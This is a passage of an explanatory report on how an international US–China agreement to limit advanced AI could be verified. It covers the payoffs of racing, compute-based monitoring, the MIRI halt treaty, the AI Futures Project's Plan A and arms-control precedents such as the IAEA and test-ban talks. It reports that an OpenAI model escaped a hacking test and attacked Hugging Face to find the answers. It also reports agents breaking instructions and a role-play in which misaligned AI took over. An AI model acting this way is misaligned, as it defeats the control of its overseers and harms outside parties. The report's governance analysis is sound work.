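# Verifying an international agreement on advanced AI: the proposals, and the obstacles in the United States, the EU and China

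## What is a verifiable AI agreement, and why would rivals need one?

A verifiable AI agreement is one in which governments accept limits on the most advanced AI, or supervise it jointly, and each can use evidence to check that the others comply. The idea comes from arms control, which Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies. Here the potential enemies are mainly the United States and China. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created in 2025.

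### The technology

Most proposals concern AI that does not yet exist, or the work that might lead to it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly everything. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a game-theoretic study of a moratorium, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) define it slightly differently, as AI that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all economically relevant domains". They add that no agreed definition exists, which makes a ban harder to draft.

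A developer makes a model by training it. Software feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and corrects its mistakes by adjusting numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections between many simple processing units. The finished weights are in effect the model, and anyone with a copy can run it on suitable chips. The first stage of training uses the most computation and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

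Running the finished model to produce answers or actions is called inference. It also needs many chips, partly because more than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, and partly because newer "reasoning" models work through many intermediate steps before they answer. People in the field call all this computing power "compute" and measure the size of a training run in FLOP, meaning individual arithmetic operations.

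### Dangers that cross borders

Governments have a motive for an agreement because advanced AI could cause harm that they cannot stop at their own borders. One such harm is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Another is misuse. The UN panel reports that in spring 2026, advanced models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. This software is used worldwide, and attackers can use the same ability as defenders. A model that helps terrorists build a biological weapon would also endanger countries that had no say in its release.

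The race itself may also be dangerous. Competitors have a reason to skimp on safety, and a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive military lead has a reason to act before that happens. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that China or Russia might rationally attack American data centres or chip factories to stop a superintelligence project.

The size of these risks is disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The UN panel wrote in July 2026 that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that cases of agents violating them are accumulating. Both can be right, since an agent that breaks an instruction is still far from being one that nobody can stop. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys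 of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more. These estimates are informed opinion, and nobody can measure the probability directly.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argued that states were not then in a race to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in cutting-edge systems and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries.

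### Rule, monitoring, verification, enforcement

Suppose a treaty says that no country may train a model with more than a set number of operations unless the model then passes a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. That clause is the rule. Monitoring is gathering relevant data, such as chip counts, power readings, training records and satellite photographs. Verification is judging from those data whether a country has complied. Enforcement is what the other parties do if they judge that it has not, from demanding an explanation to restarting their own programmes.

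People often call all of this "verification", which obscures the different ways an agreement can fail. Inspectors may collect excellent data that nobody can interpret, or prove a violation that nobody is willing to respond to. The rule itself may also be inadequate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that a verifier could establish beyond doubt that a model stayed under the limit on operations, yet the limit might do nothing about the danger that prompted it. Whether governments want a rule is a separate question.

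In this literature, the country under inspection is the "prover" and the party that checks it is the "verifier". In an agreement between rivals, each country has both roles.

### Why countries that prefer restraint may race

Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10%. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers equally disastrous. Katzke and Futerman use this example to show that a state concerned only with its own survival would go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. Evidence that lowered its estimate of the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10% would reverse the decision.

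Evidence of that kind is enough only if the country would hold back once it felt sure its rival would too. That is the case in a trust dilemma, where each side does best when both hold back and races only because it fears the other will. The evidence is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both end up worse off than if both had held back.

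The table gives one country's payoff in arbitrary units. The prisoner's dilemma figures come from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of an AI pause. Gan's example assumes a 20% chance of catastrophe when only one country races. Raising that chance to 40% in Gan's formula, with everything else unchanged, produces a trust dilemma.

| What happens | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in a trust dilemma |
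|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| This country races, its rival holds back | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| This country holds back, its rival races | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country whose rival holds back gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both countries race and get 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 each. In the trust dilemma, a country that races while its rival holds back gets only 2.2, so each country does best by doing what its rival does. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will.

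This is why Katzke and Futerman, who think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance does not help, because a country that knows its rival is holding back still gains 0.7 by cheating. Verification then has to make cheating a worse choice than complying.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In this model, any country that slows down for safety immediately becomes less secure. But this measure of security leaves out catastrophe, and most of the conclusion follows from that omission. Katzke and Futerman focus on catastrophe. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race towards it is also more likely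 to provoke an attack, and losing control of the result would be far worse.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, either view can be right, depending on how bad loss of control would be relative to the prize for winning and how far apart the competitors are. The temptation to race is strongest when they are nearly level. If the feared harm is great enough, both sides pause out of self-interest. Intermediate cases include trust dilemmas and lopsided situations in which the leader would pause but the laggard sees a chance to overtake. They think the scope for a moratorium currently looks limited but is growing as fear of loss of control spreads.

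No one has measured these payoffs, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values the model assigns to survival and strategic control. Governments act on their own estimates of the payoffs, and Washington's may differ from Beijing's. A negotiator who cannot tell which game the other side thinks it is playing has to plan for the prisoner's dilemma.

### When cheating stops paying

In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell give a useful model of this kind of cheat, a party that will break the rules if it can do so unseen but does not want to be caught. They were writing about computer protocols but suggest that the description also fits politics and diplomacy. They aim to guarantee some minimum chance of detection, which is much more efficient than making cheating impossible. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled versions of a calculation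 and the other opens one at random to check it. This check catches a doctored version half the time, and using ten versions raises the chance to nine in ten.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the model to states and gives the condition for deterrence:

**chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating**

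If a country would gain 10 by cheating and lose 40 if caught, the chance of detection must exceed 25% (10 divided by 40) to deter it. The loss must include everything the country forfeits by being caught, so if it also forfeits the gain, the loss is 50 and the threshold drops to 20%. By the same calculation, Gan's figures give a threshold of about 32%. Cheating gains 0.7 over compliance, and being caught cuts the payoff from 3.2 to 1.0, a loss of 2.2.

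Small chances of detection add up over repeated checks. If each monthly check independently has a 5% chance of exposing a hidden training run, a six-month run has a 26% chance of being exposed.

However, this condition concerns only a country's incentive to try. At Gan's threshold of 32%, an attempt would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that wanted to hold the chance of success to 10% would need a 90% chance of detecting the attempt in time.

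The formula's most serious omission is that the gain from cheating may be too large for any penalty to deter. If the penalty is 40, a gain of 40 requires certain detection, and no detection rate is enough for a larger gain. Superintelligence might offer such a gain. A state that had won a decisive military advantage could ignore sanctions and protests, so the penalty would shrink as the gain grew. Detection would then matter only if it came while other countries could still respond. This danger is usually called "breakout", which means leaving or breaking an agreement and racing to the forbidden capability before anyone can react. The formula does not cover open breakout, because a country that breaks out openly no longer cares whether it is detected.

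The penalty must also be credible. In Gan's example it is, because the injured country gains by restarting its own programme (1.0 instead of 0.6). If responding would hurt that country more than tolerating the violation, a potential violator would have no reason to expect the penalty. False alarms also weaken deterrence, as Cankaya notes. If monitoring equipment often malfunctions, a cheat can blame a real violation on a fault, and a verifier that treats every fault as cheating will soon destroy the agreement.

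### Why most proposals check compute

Most of what goes into AI is hard for a verifier to see, because data, algorithms and weights are easy to copy and share. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* concludes that present techniques do not let outsiders reliably verify a model's inner workings, so examining the model itself does not solve the problem.

The UN board's first argument for focusing on compute is that AI developers need more and more of it. The amount used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Chips are also physical, and large clusters of them fill data centres, which are easier to find than a dataset. Inspectors can count chips and measure their capabilities, and suppliers can refuse to sell them.

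The supply chain is also narrow. According to the UN panel, three firms each hold at least 80% of their global market: ASML in Europe for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in East Asia for manufacturing leading-edge chips, and NVIDIA in the United States for designing AI chips. Ownership of computing power is nearly as concentrated. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters and China had 15%, so an agreement between the two governments could cover 90% of that computing power. These figures leave out any clusters that aren't publicly known, and a country planning to cheat would keep some of its chips hidden.

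Compute is still only an indirect measure of what a model can do, which is what worries governments, and it has become a less reliable one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent improvements have come increasingly from refinements after the first stage of training and from extra computing at the time of use, so the size of the original training run is a weaker guide to capability than it was. Developers can also spread training across several sites, so that it depends less on one conspicuous cluster. And they can cheaply train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Because distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, it cannot by itself advance the frontier. Control over chips therefore constrains the first country to reach a dangerous capability more than it constrains those that follow.

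## What rules have been proposed?

The proposals range from a near-total halt on frontier development to a duty to report new models. Stricter rules are not necessarily harder to check. A verifier needs to know roughly what the big clusters of chips are doing to enforce a ban on very large training runs, but it needs to know what a model was asked to do and what the model wrote to enforce a ban on using a lawful model for fraud.

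### A halt led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty that would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Like Cankaya, they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They believe that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence (give it goals compatible with human interests) and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

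The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test for. It gets around this with a legal presumption: anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then only have to check the limits, which concern the compute used in training:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), the treaty would ban training runs.
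- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers could train freely.
- For models that predate the treaty, it would ban further training above 10²³ FLOP.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They set the top limit low to allow for better algorithms. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about three times that limit. Companies could keep running the 50 to 100 existing models that exceed it, and a technical body could allow larger training runs for uses it judged safe, such as self-driving cars.

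Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared facility open to monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Private owners could keep their chips, but they might have to move small clusters into larger centres and use them remotely.

An unregistered cluster of sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so it is poorly suited to building a forbidden new model. It is better suited to modifying an existing one, because anyone can download the weights of many models and the cluster would pass the 10²³ FLOP limit in about ten weeks.

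Better algorithms would also shorten those two years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years of progress at that rate, reaching the same capability would take a ninth of the compute, and the unregistered cluster would need 81 days. A single advance can also reduce the compute needed sharply, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it cut it about sevenfold.

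For this reason the treaty would restrict research as well as training. It would cover methods that make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, methods for training it across scattered sites, and improvements in AI chip design and manufacture. The technical body would decide which work to ban and which to monitor. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research, but research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Governments would have to check compliance largely through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, which give much less exact evidence than a count of chips.

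An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the coalition by consensus. Other countries would join to get access to chips, which members could not sell to non-members without authorisation. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to cover every country because rivals outside it would soon catch up. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a halt by both countries without wider enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

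The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once several things are in place:

- alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems;
- experts agree that the methods work for superintelligence;
- strong controls exist on misuse and on the spread of models;
- a cautious development project is running under global monitoring.

The proposal leaves the details open. The Council can permanently raise the limits only by consensus, so either government could prolong the halt by withholding its agreement. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but in that time it would have to give up or disable its registered clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment.

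One of the treaty's premises may already be out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably too weak to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could let people keep running them and concentrate on training. Coding agents then spread quickly in early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. If existing models can do a large part of AI research, inspectors would also have to police how people use them, which Scher and colleagues warn is more invasive.

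They accept that the political will for a halt does not exist, and outline gradual steps towards one. The United States and China might begin by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The two countries would then notify each other of large training runs and test verification methods together before accepting binding limits.

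### Plan A: slower progress under mutual inspection

The main alternative to a halt is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Vice President JD Vance read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the new scenario's six authors, set out four principles in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

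The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would gain time by banning "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, faster and faster, while letting progress continue at roughly its historical pace. One way to slow an explosion is to restrict the compute available for research. In a follow-up list of open questions, the AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut would make the explosion about six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. Most of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

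Research would also be open. Data centres that train models would publish logs of their activity, including the designs and training methods they use, while those that serve customers would stay private. Outside scientists could then look for dangerous practices and hidden biases. The verifier would have to confirm that no one is training a model in a private centre.

The team expects slower and more open research to spread advanced AI widely, because companies in several countries could catch up with the leader. That would make it harder for one company or president to control all the most capable AI.

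The last principle is that progress should be reversible. Countries would keep building data centres during the deal, so if it collapsed, a new race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. Each side would therefore need a way to destroy the chips the other had added since the deal began.

Plan A has no world regulator, and Kokotajlo says the misconception that frustrates him most is that it does. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could see what it allowed. If they disliked it, they would argue, bargain or threaten. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author contributed to the scenario, describes a more formal arrangement, in which both countries raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and rate. The two governments would then have to agree on how to measure capability. Kokotajlo's version requires only that each can see what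 the other is doing, but it leaves more to argue about.

Development would stop completely twice. The first pause, in 2029, would last about six months while the two countries installed verification equipment. The second would come when AI matched the best human experts in essentially every profession. Astral Codex Ten puts this in the mid-2030s, although Kokotajlo said the late 2030s in the interview. The team thinks people could contain such AI in guarded data centres and use it to work on alignment. If alignment remained unsolved, the pause could last indefinitely.

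The world would still change enormously in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and governments limit economic growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and trading permits for it. The plan also calls for limits on robots, and inspectors would have to check those limits too. The AI Futures Project admits it has no measure of robot performance as convenient as operations per second is for chips.

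Kokotajlo and his co-authors give a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He thinks open research is probably the least likely part of the plan, and some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would be enough.

The timetable is another weakness. The scenario's deal begins in 2029, but in July 2026 Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same.

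The team has tested the idea in about ten role-playing exercises, which went better on average than the roughly 90 that began with a race. However, the players started from an informal agreement between the two governments, so the exercises cannot show whether governments would reach one. In one exercise, the countries restricted compute but could not see how it was being used. Little alignment work got done, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

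### Why some want a halt and others want managed progress

Both camps want a verified deal between the United States and China that starts with chips. Kokotajlo and his co-author Thomas Larsen also commented on a draft of the Scher paper. The camps disagree about whether anyone should build AI as capable as the best human experts before solving alignment.

Kokotajlo's main objection to a halt is that it would probably break down, after which AI development would resume at full speed. Astral Codex Ten gives the examples of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and New START, the US–Russian treaty on nuclear weapons that expired in 2026. A long halt also gives a secret project time to overtake everyone else, whereas governments that continue developing AI can adjust their pace to stay ahead of it. Improving chips and algorithms could bring dangerous training within reach of hardware too common to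 monitor. A halt would also forgo or delay benefits such as new medicines.

Scher and colleagues designed the research ban to slow that technical drift. They doubt that a pause of, say, five years would be long enough, and point out that governments could end a long halt early if alignment turned out to be easy. They call relying on AI to solve alignment an irresponsible gamble, because early AGI (which they define as AI that performs at human level in all cognitive domains) may be neither aligned nor controllable. They would also halt development before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research, because once such a model exists, inspectors would have to control its use as well as training.

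The dispute is largely about how long an agreement could last and whether people could contain expert-level AI. Evidence that stable deals can last for decades would move Kokotajlo towards supporting a halt. A recent incident gives some reason to doubt that people could contain such AI. During a hacking test, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers. Plan A's data centres would have far stronger defences, but they would also have to contain far more capable AI.

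The researcher Tom Davidson proposes a middle position, which is to restrict hardware but let algorithms improve. He calls the chips that Plan A would accumulate "dry tinder", because a renewed race could put them to use at once. Under his version, if the deal failed, the racers would first have to build more data centres, which takes time. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable alternative but replies that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, that existing safety methods might not work on new designs, and that extra compute could allow safer but less efficient AI. Davidson's version has a clear advantage for verification, because counting chips is easier than deciding which research is permissible. The AI Futures Project agrees that limiting compute would be more enforceable than its own plan.

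Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure under Plan A is that regulators approve a dangerous system because they wrongly think it is safe. Better verification would not prevent this. A halt postpones the judgement about safety, but governments would have to make it when they decided whether to end the halt.

### Rules that leave development open

Cankaya lists five rules that the United States, China and others might agree on without stopping development:

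- **Readable reasoning.** Developers would keep a model's written intermediate steps understandable and avoid "neuralese", in which a model reasons in numbers that people cannot read.
- **Registration.** Developers would report AI systems during and after training. They would also give an independent body a cryptographic commitment to each saved version, a short code that fixes the record without revealing it.
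- **Approval before use.** A system might have to pass a standard set of tests before anyone used it, including inside the company that made it.
- **Banned uses.** Examples include fraud, covert influence campaigns and helping unapproved users with dangerous work in biology or chemistry.
- **Regular summits.** Leaders in research and government would meet once or twice a year to share safety findings and update their standards.

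Every proposal except the summits needs verification. Cankaya argues that the checks may have to withstand deliberate cheating, especially if the rules cover military AI and a cheat could gain a strategic advantage. A government could comply with limits on a model's total training compute and on the share of a data centre's work that is training, and still use an approved model for a banned purpose, which Cankaya considers the hardest violation to detect. He therefore wants evidence that identifies every computation, so that inspectors can later examine a random sample.

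Cankaya defines readable reasoning as written steps that accurately reflect what the model is doing and that the model cannot do the task without. Even a perfect record of the text would not establish either point, so inspectors would have to run experiments on the model.

Negotiators could also require companies to report serious incidents, a rule that is not on Cankaya's list. It would restrict developers very little, but a verifier would have to find out what they had left out of their reports. Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems and told OpenAI. But if an incident stayed inside one company's network, there might be no outside witness, and the verifier would depend on internal logs and whistleblowers.

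### Who would do the checking?

One model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested a similar body that could inspect the most advanced projects and require audits. The technical body in Scher and colleagues' treaty would be less independent. The United States and China could each veto its decisions, and it would have to give both countries all its information for their own separate verification.

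*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that a single international institution develop advanced AI while its members ban such work everywhere else. This idea is often called a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Members could observe the most advanced work directly, but they would still need inspectors to look for secret projects elsewhere and strong security to stop their own staff from taking the results home.

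Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed a lighter system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), modelled on the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping. An international organisation would certify countries whose regulation met its standards, and members could refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries. Its inspectors would mostly examine regulators rather than data centres, so governments might accept them more readily. But the system would do little to expose a government hiding its own military project, which is what rivals worry about most.

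| Proposal | Parties | Central limit | What must be verified | What stays permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt (Scher and colleagues) | United States and China, then as many countries as possible | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; no research towards superintelligence | Location and use of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents; chip production; researchers' work | Existing models, small training runs, applied research |
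| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | United States and China, later all countries with major AI programmes or a key role in making chips | No intelligence explosion; a pause at the level of top human experts | Location of chips; use of research compute; absence of training in private centres | Gradual progress, commercial use, new data centres |
| Hardware cap (Davidson) | As in Plan A | No new AI data centres | Number and location of chips; construction; chip production | Better algorithms, use of existing chips |
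| Joint laboratory (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Member countries | Only the laboratory develops advanced AI | Absence of rival projects; the laboratory's own security and conduct | Less advanced AI elsewhere |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Countries that want access to members' markets | National rules must meet international standards | Whether national regulators enforce the standards | Civilian AI that meets the standards |
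| Example rules (Cankaya) | United States, China and others | Registration, approval, readable reasoning, banned uses | Individual computations and the models that perform them | Development and use of approved systems for any purpose not on the banned list |

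## What does arms control show about checking a rival?

Most plans for checking AI borrow from arms control, whose inspectors have worked at some of the most secret sites in rival countries. Inspectors also once missed a nuclear weapons programme at a site they visited twice a year.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, presents the dispute as a warning to anyone designing limits on AI.

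The positions changed a good deal over three years, as shown by Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII* and an April 1963 press report, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

| Date | Yearly inspections the United States wanted | Yearly inspections the Soviet Union would allow |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | No new figure | 0 |
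| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–4, which Moscow believed an American negotiator had offered |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4 (reportedly 30 over seven years) | 2 or 3, with hints of withdrawing the offer |
| July 1963 | No new figure | 0 |

The United States held that science should determine the number, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, and some of the fall from 20 did follow new information about detection. But seismic measurements cannot determine how much risk of a hidden test a government should accept. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about that risk.

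By April the two sides were only one or two visits a year apart and still failed to agree, so the number of visits was probably not the main obstacle. They also disagreed about who would inspect, how large an area inspectors could search and which tremors would justify a visit. Khrushchev regarded more than three visits as equivalent to spying. In a 1962 telegram reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, the American ambassador in Moscow reported that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate Soviet missiles. The ambassador thought Khrushchev probably cared even more about hiding how weak the Soviet Union was. A country behind in AI could have the same reason to keep inspectors out.

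After Khrushchev ruled out all inspections, the negotiators dropped underground tests and finished a treaty in 10 days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where both sides thought their existing detection systems were good enough. Such systems, which include satellites and intelligence, later became known as "national technical means". The treaty also banned peaceful explosions in those places, because they were hard to tell from weapons tests. An AI agreement could make similar compromises by covering every very large training run, including harmless ones, and leaving out small runs that nobody could detect.

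A drawback of the compromise was that it still allowed underground tests. In August 1963, before the treaty had taken effect, American officials began preparing a series of larger ones.

### How nuclear inspectors check a declaration

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) starts from what a country declares about its nuclear material and the design of its facilities. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens the next step to auditing a bank. Inspectors check a plant's records against the country's reports, then check that the material is there by counting and weighing items, measuring their radiation and sending small samples to a laboratory.

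Inspectors fit seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material or run equipment between visits, which an audit cannot show. Because an audit covers only material the country has declared, they also collect environmental samples, such as dust wiped from surfaces, which can contain traces of highly enriched uranium or plutonium where there should be none.

How often IAEA inspectors visit depends on the type of nuclear material. IAEA training slides give detection goals of one, three or twelve months, based on roughly how long it would take to turn each type into a bomb. An AI inspectorate would need to base its own intervals on how long a forbidden training run takes.

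In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 190 countries. Work on a similar scale in 2014 cost about €163 million and used more than 23,000 seals (IAEA, 2015). That cost is of the same order of magnitude as the cost of developing one leading AI model.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Until 1991, IAEA inspectors visited the declared buildings at Iraq's Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre twice a year. Those buildings covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992). Dimitri Perricos, who led the inspectors, said in remarks quoted by the Washington Institute that Iraq did most of its secret development work in a part of the site they had never visited. At the time, inspectors could use only declarations and their own findings, not sources such as press reports, according to Pursuit's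 *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections*.

Iraq's programme escaped detection for a decade. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors unconditional access to people, documents and sites, but Iraq still hid what it could. Baute (2004), who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, recounts in *Timeline Iraq* that Iraq handed over large quantities of documents only in 1995, after the former head of its weapons programmes had left the country.

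The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. It has helped, but proving that a country has no hidden programme remains difficult. In 2024 the IAEA could conclude that *all* nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 190 countries. For most of the others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

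Inspectors also need to stay in the country. They were absent from Iraq between the end of 1998 and late 2002, and Baute says that satellite images and defectors' stories could not replace them. When they returned, they carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites and by March 2003 had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and the American-led search that followed found nothing to contradict the inspectors.

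Something similar is happening in Iran. By June 2026 inspectors had been shut out for almost a year from the nuclear sites attacked in June 2025, and the IAEA (2026) said it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material there. That material includes 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). In September, Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026) reported that inspectors had had virtually no access to Iran's nuclear facilities for six months. If inspectors lost track of a country's AI chips for a year, they would face the same problem, because a new count could not show whether any had gone missing in the meantime.

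### Inspection on demand, and no inspection at all

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows inspectors to visit undeclared sites. Any member that suspects another can request a "challenge inspection" from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The accused country cannot refuse, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

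The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the accused country some protection. The country has to provide access only to establish facts relevant to the accusation, and it may protect sensitive information through what is called managed access. For example, the hosts might cover equipment or log off computers, and the inspectors might test samples only for the presence or absence of banned chemicals. Data centre inspections would need much the same arrangement to protect trade secrets.

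However, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations. One reason may be that the OPCW has resolved a range of problems more quietly, through informal clarification and technical help (UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, 2023). *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, June 2026) suggests another reason, which is that countries do not request these inspections when a great power protects the violator. The paper proposes that under an AI treaty, unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

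The convention has worked much better for weapons that countries admit to having. By 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes according to the Arms Control Association's *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, which seemed to have been eliminated by 2016. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reports that OPCW investigations later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014.

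The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union belonged to it while running Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people. Western governments learned how large the programme was from two defectors, in 1989 and 1992.

In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. Wasil and colleagues report two objections: inspections might expose companies' proprietary information, and a country could still cheat by hiding work in facilities it had no duty to declare. Inspections thorough enough to find that hidden work would put more proprietary information at risk. AI companies and their governments could raise both objections to an AI agreement.

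Wasil and colleagues blame the failure to detect Biopreparat on the lack of verification. Inspectors might have helped, but Iraq had inspectors and its programme still went undetected until after a war. Defectors exposed Biopreparat, and an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Routine inspection did not make the first discovery in any of these cases. It may be more useful for deterring cheating at declared sites and for giving inspectors the right to follow up a tip.

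### Testing the instruments together

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they argued for years about how to measure an explosion. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site. Two years later the governments signed new verification rules and the treaty took effect.

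Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control. They think verification research may also be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals on AI. Scher and colleagues include joint tests among their first steps towards a halt. The nuclear scientists had an easier job, though, because they were measuring a single physical quantity. They also had plenty of time, since the treaty they were trying to rescue was already 14 years old.

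### Who does the inspecting?

For 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both groups were there under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty to check that the other side was not producing banned missiles.

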